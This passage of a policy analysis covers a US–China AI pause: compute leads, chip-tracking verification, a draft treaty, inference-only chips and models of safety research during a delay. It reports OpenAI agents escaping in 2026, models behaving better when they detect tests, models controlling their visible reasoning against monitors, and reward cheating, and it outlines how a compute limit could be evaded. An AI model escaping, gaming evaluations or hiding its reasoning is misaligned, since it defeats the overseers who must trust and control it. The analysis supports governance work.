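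| Compute American companies keep using | Advantage over Chinese companies | Lead from compute alone | Lead if half is recovered | Lead if 6.5 months are recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |
| A sixteenth | None | None | None | None |

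Halving compute would leave the United States three to five months ahead of China. A company that cut its compute in half and then increased it at the old rate would stay about three months behind its former schedule, without falling further behind. This is the main reason ChinaTalk thinks the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

Severe limits, however, would remove most of the American advantage. The AI Futures Project has suggested leaving companies as little as 5% of their compute for making models more capable. If companies now use half their compute for that purpose (an assumption for illustration), the limit would cut that amount tenfold. The American advantage would shrink from 16 times to 1.6 times, a lead of about two months, before counting anything Chinese companies recover.

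A complete halt would shorten the American lead by a month for every month it lasted. Chinese companies would catch up with the halted frontier in about seven months if they kept learning from American work, and in about 13 months if they learned nothing from it. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year falls within that range, and MIRI's estimate of six months falls just below it. Moving past the frontier would be slower than catching up, because the Chinese companies would have nobody left to follow.

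The same reasoning applies to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If American models reached each level of capability a year late, American companies would be only about a month ahead of China if it worked entirely by itself, and roughly level if China copied them. After a two-year delay, China working by itself would be about 11 months ahead. So Trump's fear is exaggerated for a slowdown of a few months, but reasonable for a two-year slowdown unless China slows down as well.

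#### If they only delayed releases

Holding finished models back affects China differently, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March. At the present gap of seven months after release, Chinese companies match it in October. If the company instead waited until September to release it, Chinese companies would match it the following February, because they could build something as good without American help about 13 months after the American model was finished. That is two months earlier than if they still needed seven months after the release.

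The delay would therefore increase the real American lead, counted from the day the company finished the model, from nine months to 13. But the gap customers see, between the American release and its Chinese equivalent, would shrink from seven months to five. The real lead would probably grow by less than four months, since stolen secrets and second-hand training data don't depend on a release date. American companies would lose sales, though ChinaTalk does not expect all of those sales to go to Chinese companies.

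Trump could require long safety tests before release without giving up the lead he cares about. But the tests would not slow development inside the companies.

#### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so the true American lead is probably longer than seven months. An analyst writing in ChinaTalk adds two months for this, as a personal guess. Opinion about the lead can also change quickly. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 left Americans in the field "a little bit afraid" just when they had thought they were pulling away.

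The evidence on distillation is thin. The Institute for Progress based its figure on a few cases, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. American companies have published large counts of suspicious traffic, including 151 million exchanges that they attribute to Alibaba. Such counts are evidence that somebody harvested the models' answers, but not of how many months this saved.

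Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasted, China's lag would grow towards 13 months and the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign addresses. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming work from being copied, because a customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese companies have copied most in programming and are closest to the Americans there. Since AI research is mostly programming, an average lead of seven months may overstate the lead in the skill that matters most for automating that research.

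Automated research could invalidate all of these figures, because they depend on both countries continuing to advance at roughly their past rates. If American companies alone automated their research, a seven-month lead could mean a much larger difference in what the models can do. The danger for the United States is that its law forbids companies to use new models for research while Chinese companies use theirs. A wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the present lead, but American companies would lose much more ground during it if a Chinese company could build a new model in a month. The United States may therefore lose less by slowing down alone now than by doing so in a few years.

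## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

The United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped training AI models. A government can legally require companies in its own country to admit auditors, but it can't send auditors into a rival country unless that country agrees. A halt between rivals therefore depends on verification, a way for each to check that the others are complying. Most detailed verification plans rely on keeping track of AI chips.

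### Why the proposals aim at chips

Chips are much harder to hide than training methods, which a researcher can memorise, or data, which anyone can copy. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight enforcement proposals and finds that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that these proposals use as a unit. A site like the one that trained Astra would need at least ten times as much power.

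Very few companies can make such chips. The table shows the stages a chip goes through, from raw material to data centre. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

| Stage | Who does it | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic and others | Little, since ordinary chips need them too |
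| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers | ASML in the Netherlands, for all the most advanced machines | License exports and track each machine |
| Processors | TSMC in Taiwan, for most advanced ones | Put inspectors in the factory, and cap or halt output |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Compare memory sold with chips declared |
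| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Register every finished chip |
| Sale and assembly into servers | Nvidia, other designers and server makers | Examine sales records and check buyers |
| Data centre | AI and cloud companies | Inspect the site and measure its power and network traffic |

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Controlling lithography machines is probably the best way to stop a secret chip factory. Each machine weighs 200 tons, and copying the whole supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI says the machines already have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

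These control points mostly favour the United States, because ASML and TSMC are in places friendly to it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that American controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production in China more expensive. China has some leverage too, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking also needs. But it would need inspectors in American data centres to stop American companies from training on chips they already own, because it could not do that through the supply chain.

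Existing chips are the larger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and matched only 15% to particular buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked for large sites, so intelligence agencies would do better. Even so, a census that found 99% of these chips would miss about 200,000, enough for two runs the size of Astra's. Anyone hiding them would also have to hide their power supply, which is much harder.

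### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft by Scher and colleagues measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it beforehand |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

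DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The forum post *AI breakout time* gives a reason to set the limit low. Existing models help researchers build the next ones, so the closer the limit is to a dangerous capability, the faster someone who breaks the agreement can reach it.

The draft also requires the owner of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to keep them in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The chip limit also helps enforce the ban, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas 1,000 would need 12 days. Sixteen would still reach the first threshold, 10²² FLOP, in about a week.

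Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of them, and would then update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a government could not report working chips as scrap and keep using them. A large company could leave its chips where they are and keep serving customers, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely.

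Before a run in the middle band, a developer would have to report its code and data and get written approval at the site from both United States and Chinese inspectors. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would watch declared sites in person and with tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would state what their chips were computing, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

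Any member could request an inspection of a suspected secret site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But the inspection would need the consent of the whole executive council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. A government might also refuse, however, in order to protect a military secret unrelated to AI.

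The penalties start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, and economic sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a country that is trying to build superintelligence, and every member promises not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country without powerful allies, but a nuclear power might break its promise if its data centre were bombed. Between the United States and China, the main deterrent is probably that if one country resumed training, the other would too.

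Leaving the agreement would also be difficult. A member would have to give a year's notice, compared with four months in Finke's proposed treaty, and hand over or disable its monitored chips before it left. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The terms would deter a government from joining just to gain time to build up its chip industry before leaving, but they might also deter governments from joining at all.

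### Controls built into the chip

Inspectors are expensive, and governments dislike having a rival's officials in their buildings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that chips enforce some of the rules themselves, as part of a system it calls a "pause button". One mechanism is a tamper-proof cap on how much computation the hardware can do. Another is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence. A third fixes the set of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that nobody can join many small clusters into a large one. The proposal also includes model locking, which restricts how people can deploy a model.

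Al Ramiah and colleagues propose supporting these controls with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on production. Many of their ideas come from earlier work at MIRI, and they acknowledge that the hardware controls in particular aren't ready.

Better training methods will make any fixed compute limit obsolete, so one proposal would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly. Whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before, the panel would lower the limit to match. This seems workable as long as developers report their results, but a developer that had found a method that needs much less computation would have a good reason not to report it.

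### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would replace the world's AI chips with chips that can't practically train a frontier model. Factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only chips, and owners would retire their old chips once there were enough new ones.

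Training requires calculating how each weight contributed to the network's errors, and inference does not. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who wrote the paper with Fithian and others, explained in Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that only training needs. A company could fill a data centre with such chips and answer customers' questions efficiently, but neither the company nor an AI system that got control of the chips could use them to train a successor to Astra at a practical speed. The chips could also block any model that had not passed a safety test.

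The strictest version is a chip with the weights of one approved model built into its circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an existing chip of this kind, the Taalas HC1, and credits it with ten times the performance of a general AI chip. Few companies want one now, because a chip that can run only one model loses most of its value when a better model comes out a few months later. A halt would remove that drawback, but dangerous faults in the model would be harder to correct. The developer could add filters around the model but could not retrain the copy in the chip.

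Three members of the group, writing in Mint, say such a pause could last a decade or more, for two main reasons. A few governments control supplies that every chip factory needs, so a country that wanted to resume training would have trouble replacing its old chips. And anyone who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince inspectors that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. The group assumes that the United States and China would both want to pause if each could verify that the other had, but not that they would trust each other.

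The first years would be the hardest. Governments would have to monitor every advanced chip factory while manufacturers switched to the new designs. They would also have to find and register nearly all the old chips, and verify that nobody used them for training before they were retired. Fithian expects tax records to help with the search, since a business that bought $10 million of computers would lose a large deduction by hiding them. This is a good argument about companies, but it doesn't apply to secret government projects, which don't pay tax. He also concedes that the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable.

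A complete switch to inference-only chips would also stop useful research. The group suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could openly use training-capable chips for declared work. It also warns that the companies whose models were built into the chips could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

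At MIRI's estimated rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years. After three years, a developer who obeyed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began, almost seven times what DeepSeek-R1 took. To prevent this increase in capability, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and cut the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. Monitoring would extend to machines that small firms and individuals own.

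The same arithmetic is a problem for a ten-year pause. Suppose a training run takes 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many chips of the same kind could later match that run in the same time. The threefold rate is MIRI's, and the two slower ones are for comparison.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 29,600 chips | 13,200 chips | 1,700 chips |
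| 2 times | 12,500 chips | 3,100 chips | 98 chips |
| 3 times | 3,700 chips | 410 chips | 2 chips |

At the threefold rate, after a little over two years the run would fit into a site too small for satellites to find reliably, and after ten years it would fit under a desk. At the slowest rate, it would stay visible to satellites for more than five years. The group that proposed the hardwired pause accepts that the pause's length depends on this rate.

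There are two reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. First, it shows what somebody would need to match today's best models, which people could keep using during the halt. A more capable model would need more chips. Second, progress would probably slow, because researchers made these gains while they had a growing supply of chips for testing their ideas. On the other hand, AI models can now do much of the research themselves, and an inference-only chip would not stop them from inventing a better training method for someone else to use. A single discovery can also greatly reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

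New chips weaken an agreement too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that have both stopped training but keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it cheats after two years, it needs less than six months, because it has far more chips by then. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth its cost to both sides for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worth making.

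Gan assumed the costs and benefits behind these dates, so the exact months mean little. But the model is a good reason to limit chip production as well as training. Scher and colleagues would allow the executive council to cap production but would not require it to. Under the hardwired pause, the stock of chips available for cheating would shrink every year. That should largely remove Gan's problem, but it would do nothing about better algorithms.

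### Training in pieces or in disguise

Someone could try to evade the limit by dividing a training run among many small sites. The draft agreement's figures imply that seven clusters of 16 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half months if they worked as well as one large cluster. In practice they would be slower, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. The draft counts chips at different addresses as a single cluster if fast connections link them, so the sites would have to use slow ones. Repeating Astra's training this way would take more than 6,000 such clusters. These obstacles are a good safeguard for now, but only as long as nobody finds a much better way to train over slow connections. The draft would therefore ban research into training methods that work outside monitored sites.

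Disguising training as inference in a declared data centre may be easier than hiding a data centre. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring slow network cables between the chips, which allow most inference but make training impractical. However, some training now resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes to the model's attempts at tasks, and its weights can be updated afterwards. Slow cables would hinder the attempts less than the updates. Inspectors could still detect an altered model by rerunning a sample of the work with the declared model and comparing the answers.

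A government could also combine the two methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a country that develops a forbidden technique on a small secret cluster and then uses it for a larger run on monitored chips. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would check the code of every run above 10²² FLOP for unfamiliar techniques. They would probably find the forbidden one if the developer gave them the real code, but not if the larger run were also secret.

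### Progress without a large training run

The draft agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of older models, but the draft doesn't limit how long a model may compute before it answers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need a separate ability to restrict inference, for example to prevent misuse or uncontrolled automated research.

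Inspectors can also learn less about inference than about training by counting chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A halt that froze every model would therefore still allow those models to do rapidly increasing amounts of work, including AI research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers using classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to search people's conversations with AI models for signs of forbidden research. Companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the screening would provide high confidence only if it covered virtually all of them. That coverage would also give some authority a way to read, or at least scan, nearly all the world's conversations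 with AI.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* objects that nobody can verify frontier capability, and concludes that governments should control AI's most dangerous uses instead. Supporters of these agreements can reply that the agreements measure computation because nobody can measure capability. That reply is weaker now that the size of a pretraining run is a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

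### Policing research

If better algorithms weaken a compute limit over time, a long halt has to restrict the people who invent them. The draft agreement would forbid work that makes general AI models more capable or much cheaper to train, and it would forbid designing better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the forbidden work and track where they are employed. Both countries would station permanent auditors in some organisations.

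Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier development depends on so few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to that work. As a precedent for legal secrecy, they cite an American law that since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

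Nuclear weapons research also had few uses outside weapons and reactors, whereas a better way to train neural networks might help with translation or protein design. Millions of people know enough to look for one. A law could probably stop companies from funding such work and journals from publishing it, which would slow progress considerably. It couldn't reliably stop a few people with ordinary computers from continuing it, and Scher and colleagues concede that a project of that size might escape notice.

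### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors could begin with existing methods. They can identify the largest data centres from satellite images and electricity records, and officials at a few factories could track each new chip to its destination. Inside a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and confirm that they are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten think such measures are technically sufficient for new chips and declared sites, because governments could halt production or cut the power if everything else failed. They do not address whether any government would agree to this.

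It is much harder to verify what a running chip is doing without seeing the customer's data. Engineers have yet to finish the hardware intended mainly for this purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report their own location and limit how many other chips they connect to. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop controls that a hostile government couldn't break. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two, assuming governments already knew where the chips were.

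Until then, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that don't trust the monitoring could show each other everything their chips are running, or disconnect the chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Disconnecting them would be more reliable, but people would lose the use of existing models, which a moratorium is supposed to preserve.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could make a deal now, without waiting for new hardware, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. An auditor who can read the code, question the staff and watch the training runs would be difficult to deceive for long. But the auditor could also learn trade secrets and weaknesses in a rival's defences. According to research Gan cites, arms control is rare because the openness that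 proves compliance can also endanger the country that allows it.

Auditors inside known companies would not find an unknown site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed falls, and that existing proposals give it too little attention. At sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips, satellites and power records are little help, and governments would depend mostly on sales records, black-market informants and whistleblowers. The draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, but a small site has fewer employees who might report it.

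## What extra time would buy

Even a halt that every country obeyed would only provide extra time. Its value would depend on how much safety research people did during the halt, whether that research needs stronger models than the halt allows, and how many chips accumulated and how much training methods improved before it ended.

### How six weeks can become three days

Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimate that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the same delay "very substantial".

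Amodei compares six weeks with the few months that usually separate American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will become dangerous, assuming that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay. Researchers can test new methods on smaller models, so the run that starts in January should be better than one in November would have been. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model made research 6% faster (an illustrative figure), getting it 42 days late would set research back about two and a half days.

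A wait before each new model is used for AI research has a larger effect, because it repeats with every model. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate is generous, because it depends on the law taking effect in January 2027 and covering every small improvement.

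A delay can also improve safety at a company more than these dates suggest. During its partial pause in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had pretraining researchers work on safeguards, according to Axios. If it reassigns people the same way this winter, it could get six weeks of extra safety work even though dangerous capabilities arrive only days later than they otherwise would.

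### A model of safety research against a deadline

Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling. It also wants every stage of development to arrive no more than a year late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

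In the model, a company divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability rises from 0, when AI can do all the company's coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which also protects later models. The hazard, or the monthly rate at which people might permanently lose control of AI, is

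hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from each month of running the present model, v is the speed at which capability is growing, and k is the danger of each step up in capability. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of an AI takeover, which falls to 40% with regulation. Gan attributes this drop to a year's pause, which implies that a month of safety research, at the usual 5% of compute, removes 8.3% of all later danger. Because the model assumes this effect, it shows what follows if the guess is right and how much goes wrong if it is too optimistic, but it is not evidence that a year of research would work.

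### One scenario, month by month

Suppose the combined hazard from three companies is capped at about 4.9% a month, and no stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the hazard to the cap would take nearly six halvings. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes almost three months, for a total of 17.2 months. The companies have 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12-month delay. But if research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both limits. Meeting both requires research to be at least 57% as productive as assumed.

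In Gan's solution, a company builds no stronger AI for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that year, so an eighth of it then equals half of what the company started with. From month 12 to month 30, the company follows its original development schedule with that eighth and uses the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the accumulated knowledge divides the hazard by about seven after the first year and by about 114 at the end, and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%.

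Customers would get nothing for two and a half years. Gan counts this as a loss of only 13% of the value of five years' service, because growing compute makes the later years worth much more. But a company with Anthropic's chip bills could not survive 30 months without revenue, and the plan would also take away the existing models that a moratorium is supposed to leave in use. A milder version starts with seven and a half months of pure safety research, after which customers get about 39% of compute. If research is as productive as assumed, this version also leaves an 8% risk, and it gives up 4.1% of the five-year value.

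### Six rules under uncertainty

Gan compares six rules, most of which the AI Futures Project or Amodei has proposed in some form.

| Rule | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research |
| Pause, all compute to customers | Stop both kinds of research |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and give its compute to safety research |
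| Research lag | Use only models some months old to build new ones |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research, and leave capability research alone |
| Hazard ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard would pass the limit, and give the freed compute to safety research |

The ranking of these options depends on how well safety research works. Across ten versions of the model's assumptions about safety research, compute floors cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause with safety research cuts it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranges from a cut of 74 points to a rise of 24, and the research lag's effect ranges from a cut of 36 points to a rise of 12.

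A slowdown can raise the risk of catastrophe because people spend more months running dangerous models. If safety research achieved nothing, this extra exposure would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points under compute floors and by 16.8 under the lag. A safety floor would leave the chance unchanged because it would not slow development.

The other rules set a fixed delay, so the danger is greater if research is less productive than assumed. The ceiling instead limits the danger by extending the delay. At half the assumed productivity, it would delay development by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. A government afraid of losing its lead to China would be tempted to abandon the ceiling just when its companies had learned least about safety.

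### Whether the research needs stronger models

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when capability grows fastest. A one-year pause at the very start, with the freed compute going to safety research, therefore has little downside and makes almost everything that follows safer. It cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

Suppose instead that safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final models. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, but waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% for an immediate pause. After about month 17 of the original scenario, further pausing adds more danger from the model already in use than the research removes.

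Some evidence suggests that stronger models are easier to align. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for the larger Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, newer models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

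Some safety methods become less useful as models improve. Researchers now catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes there better than earlier models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective. He wants a successor to this kind of monitoring before developers pass a common limit. If researchers spent a year mainly on reading models' reasoning, much of that work might be useless for the next generation of models.

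### Whether a year or two would be enough

Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

The best evidence that time helps comes from monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped. It then paused some training and extended its monitoring, and when another escape occurred in September, an alert came within 15 minutes. These were two different incidents, the automatic shutdown still failed, and OpenAI had needed money and attention as well as time. Even so, the company fixed a serious weakness within weeks. Preventative controls are harder to build than alarms, and Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing.

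Evidence about alignment is much weaker. Fist and Khan describe an experiment on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model, while two human researchers closed 23%. This suggests that AI could make safety research far more productive. But the experiment covered only one problem, which had a measurable score, and nobody has shown how improving such scores would lower the chance of losing control. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with pretraining if it accelerates as much as it could.

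The table uses Gan's equations to show how much depends on this. It models a pause at the start of the scenario, with the freed compute going to safety research. It assumes that the risk without the pause is 75%, that early knowledge keeps its full value, and that development resumes at its old pace afterward.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a one-year pause | Risk after a two-year pause |
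|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 15% | 3% |
| Half | 38% | 16% |
| A quarter | 56% | 39% |
| A tenth | 68% | 61% |
| None | 76% | 76% |

Amodei is right if research is at least half as productive as guessed in the model. If it is only a tenth as productive, even two years would achieve little, and two years is longer than the American lead. The result also depends on the starting risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. At the guessed productivity, a one-year pause would cut a 10% risk to about 1%.

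This helps explain why Lifland believes safety needs many years. A fall from 75% to 15% is a large reduction, but a 15% chance of losing control forever is still far above the very small risk that Amodei hopes for. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. Nobody has evidence that would settle this, and a better measure of what safety research achieves would probably be one of the most useful results of a pause.

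### What accumulates during a pause

Chip factories would keep working during a pause unless governments stopped them. If usable compute grows by a factor r each year and the pause lasts T years, the first training run afterwards can be larger than the last one before it by a factor of

r^T

With r = 3 and T = 2, the run can be nine times as large, an effect called compute overhang. Better training methods add to the overhang. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as MIRI estimates, the run would be equivalent to one 81 times as large as the old one. The table shows how a halt to chip production would change the overhang.

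| Chip production during a two-year pause | Size of the first run afterwards | Its worth with better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 9 times | 81 times |
| Stops after a year | 3 times | 27 times |
| Stops at once | No larger | 9 times |

Stopping chip production immediately removes the jump in chips but not the jump in methods. Methods would probably improve more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, so the last column is best read as an upper range.

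Governments could also lift the limit gradually. Suppose that after the two years they let the largest permitted run triple every four months. After a year it would be 27 times the old size. The chips would also have grown 27-fold since the limit began, so the limit would no longer matter. Developers would have caught up with their original schedule in steps that they could test. If the limit rose only threefold a year, as fast as the chips, the size of training runs would stay two years behind.

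In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous stages faster. Gan assumes that a step up in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Nora Belrose, who warns about sudden jumps, assumes that a faster step is more dangerous. Gan accepts that a pause could raise the risk if danger grew faster than speed.

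### How soon a delay would have to start

Pretraining progress has sped up sharply. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which here measures how badly they predict the company's own code. In a report for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

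OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* matches levels of loss with abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and models below 0.8 have transformed work in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he cannot predict what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

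The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using the computing power that had built up. OpenAI similarly gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in compute, and only some to automation. If gw is right, the sevenfold figure reflects a company catching up and should fall. OpenAI's catch-up would also be a real example of overhang. A halt that stopped large pretraining runs but let research and chip production continue might end the same way, with every company catching up at once.

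Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on a general index of capability, while o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pausing only pretraining might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be good but other ways of slowing down would be better.

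Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a less dramatic estimate from METR of a twofold speed-up in Anthropic's capabilities as a whole, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains than forecasts based on benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts that give precise dates, but a model can be unreliable at messy office work and still be dangerously good at hacking.

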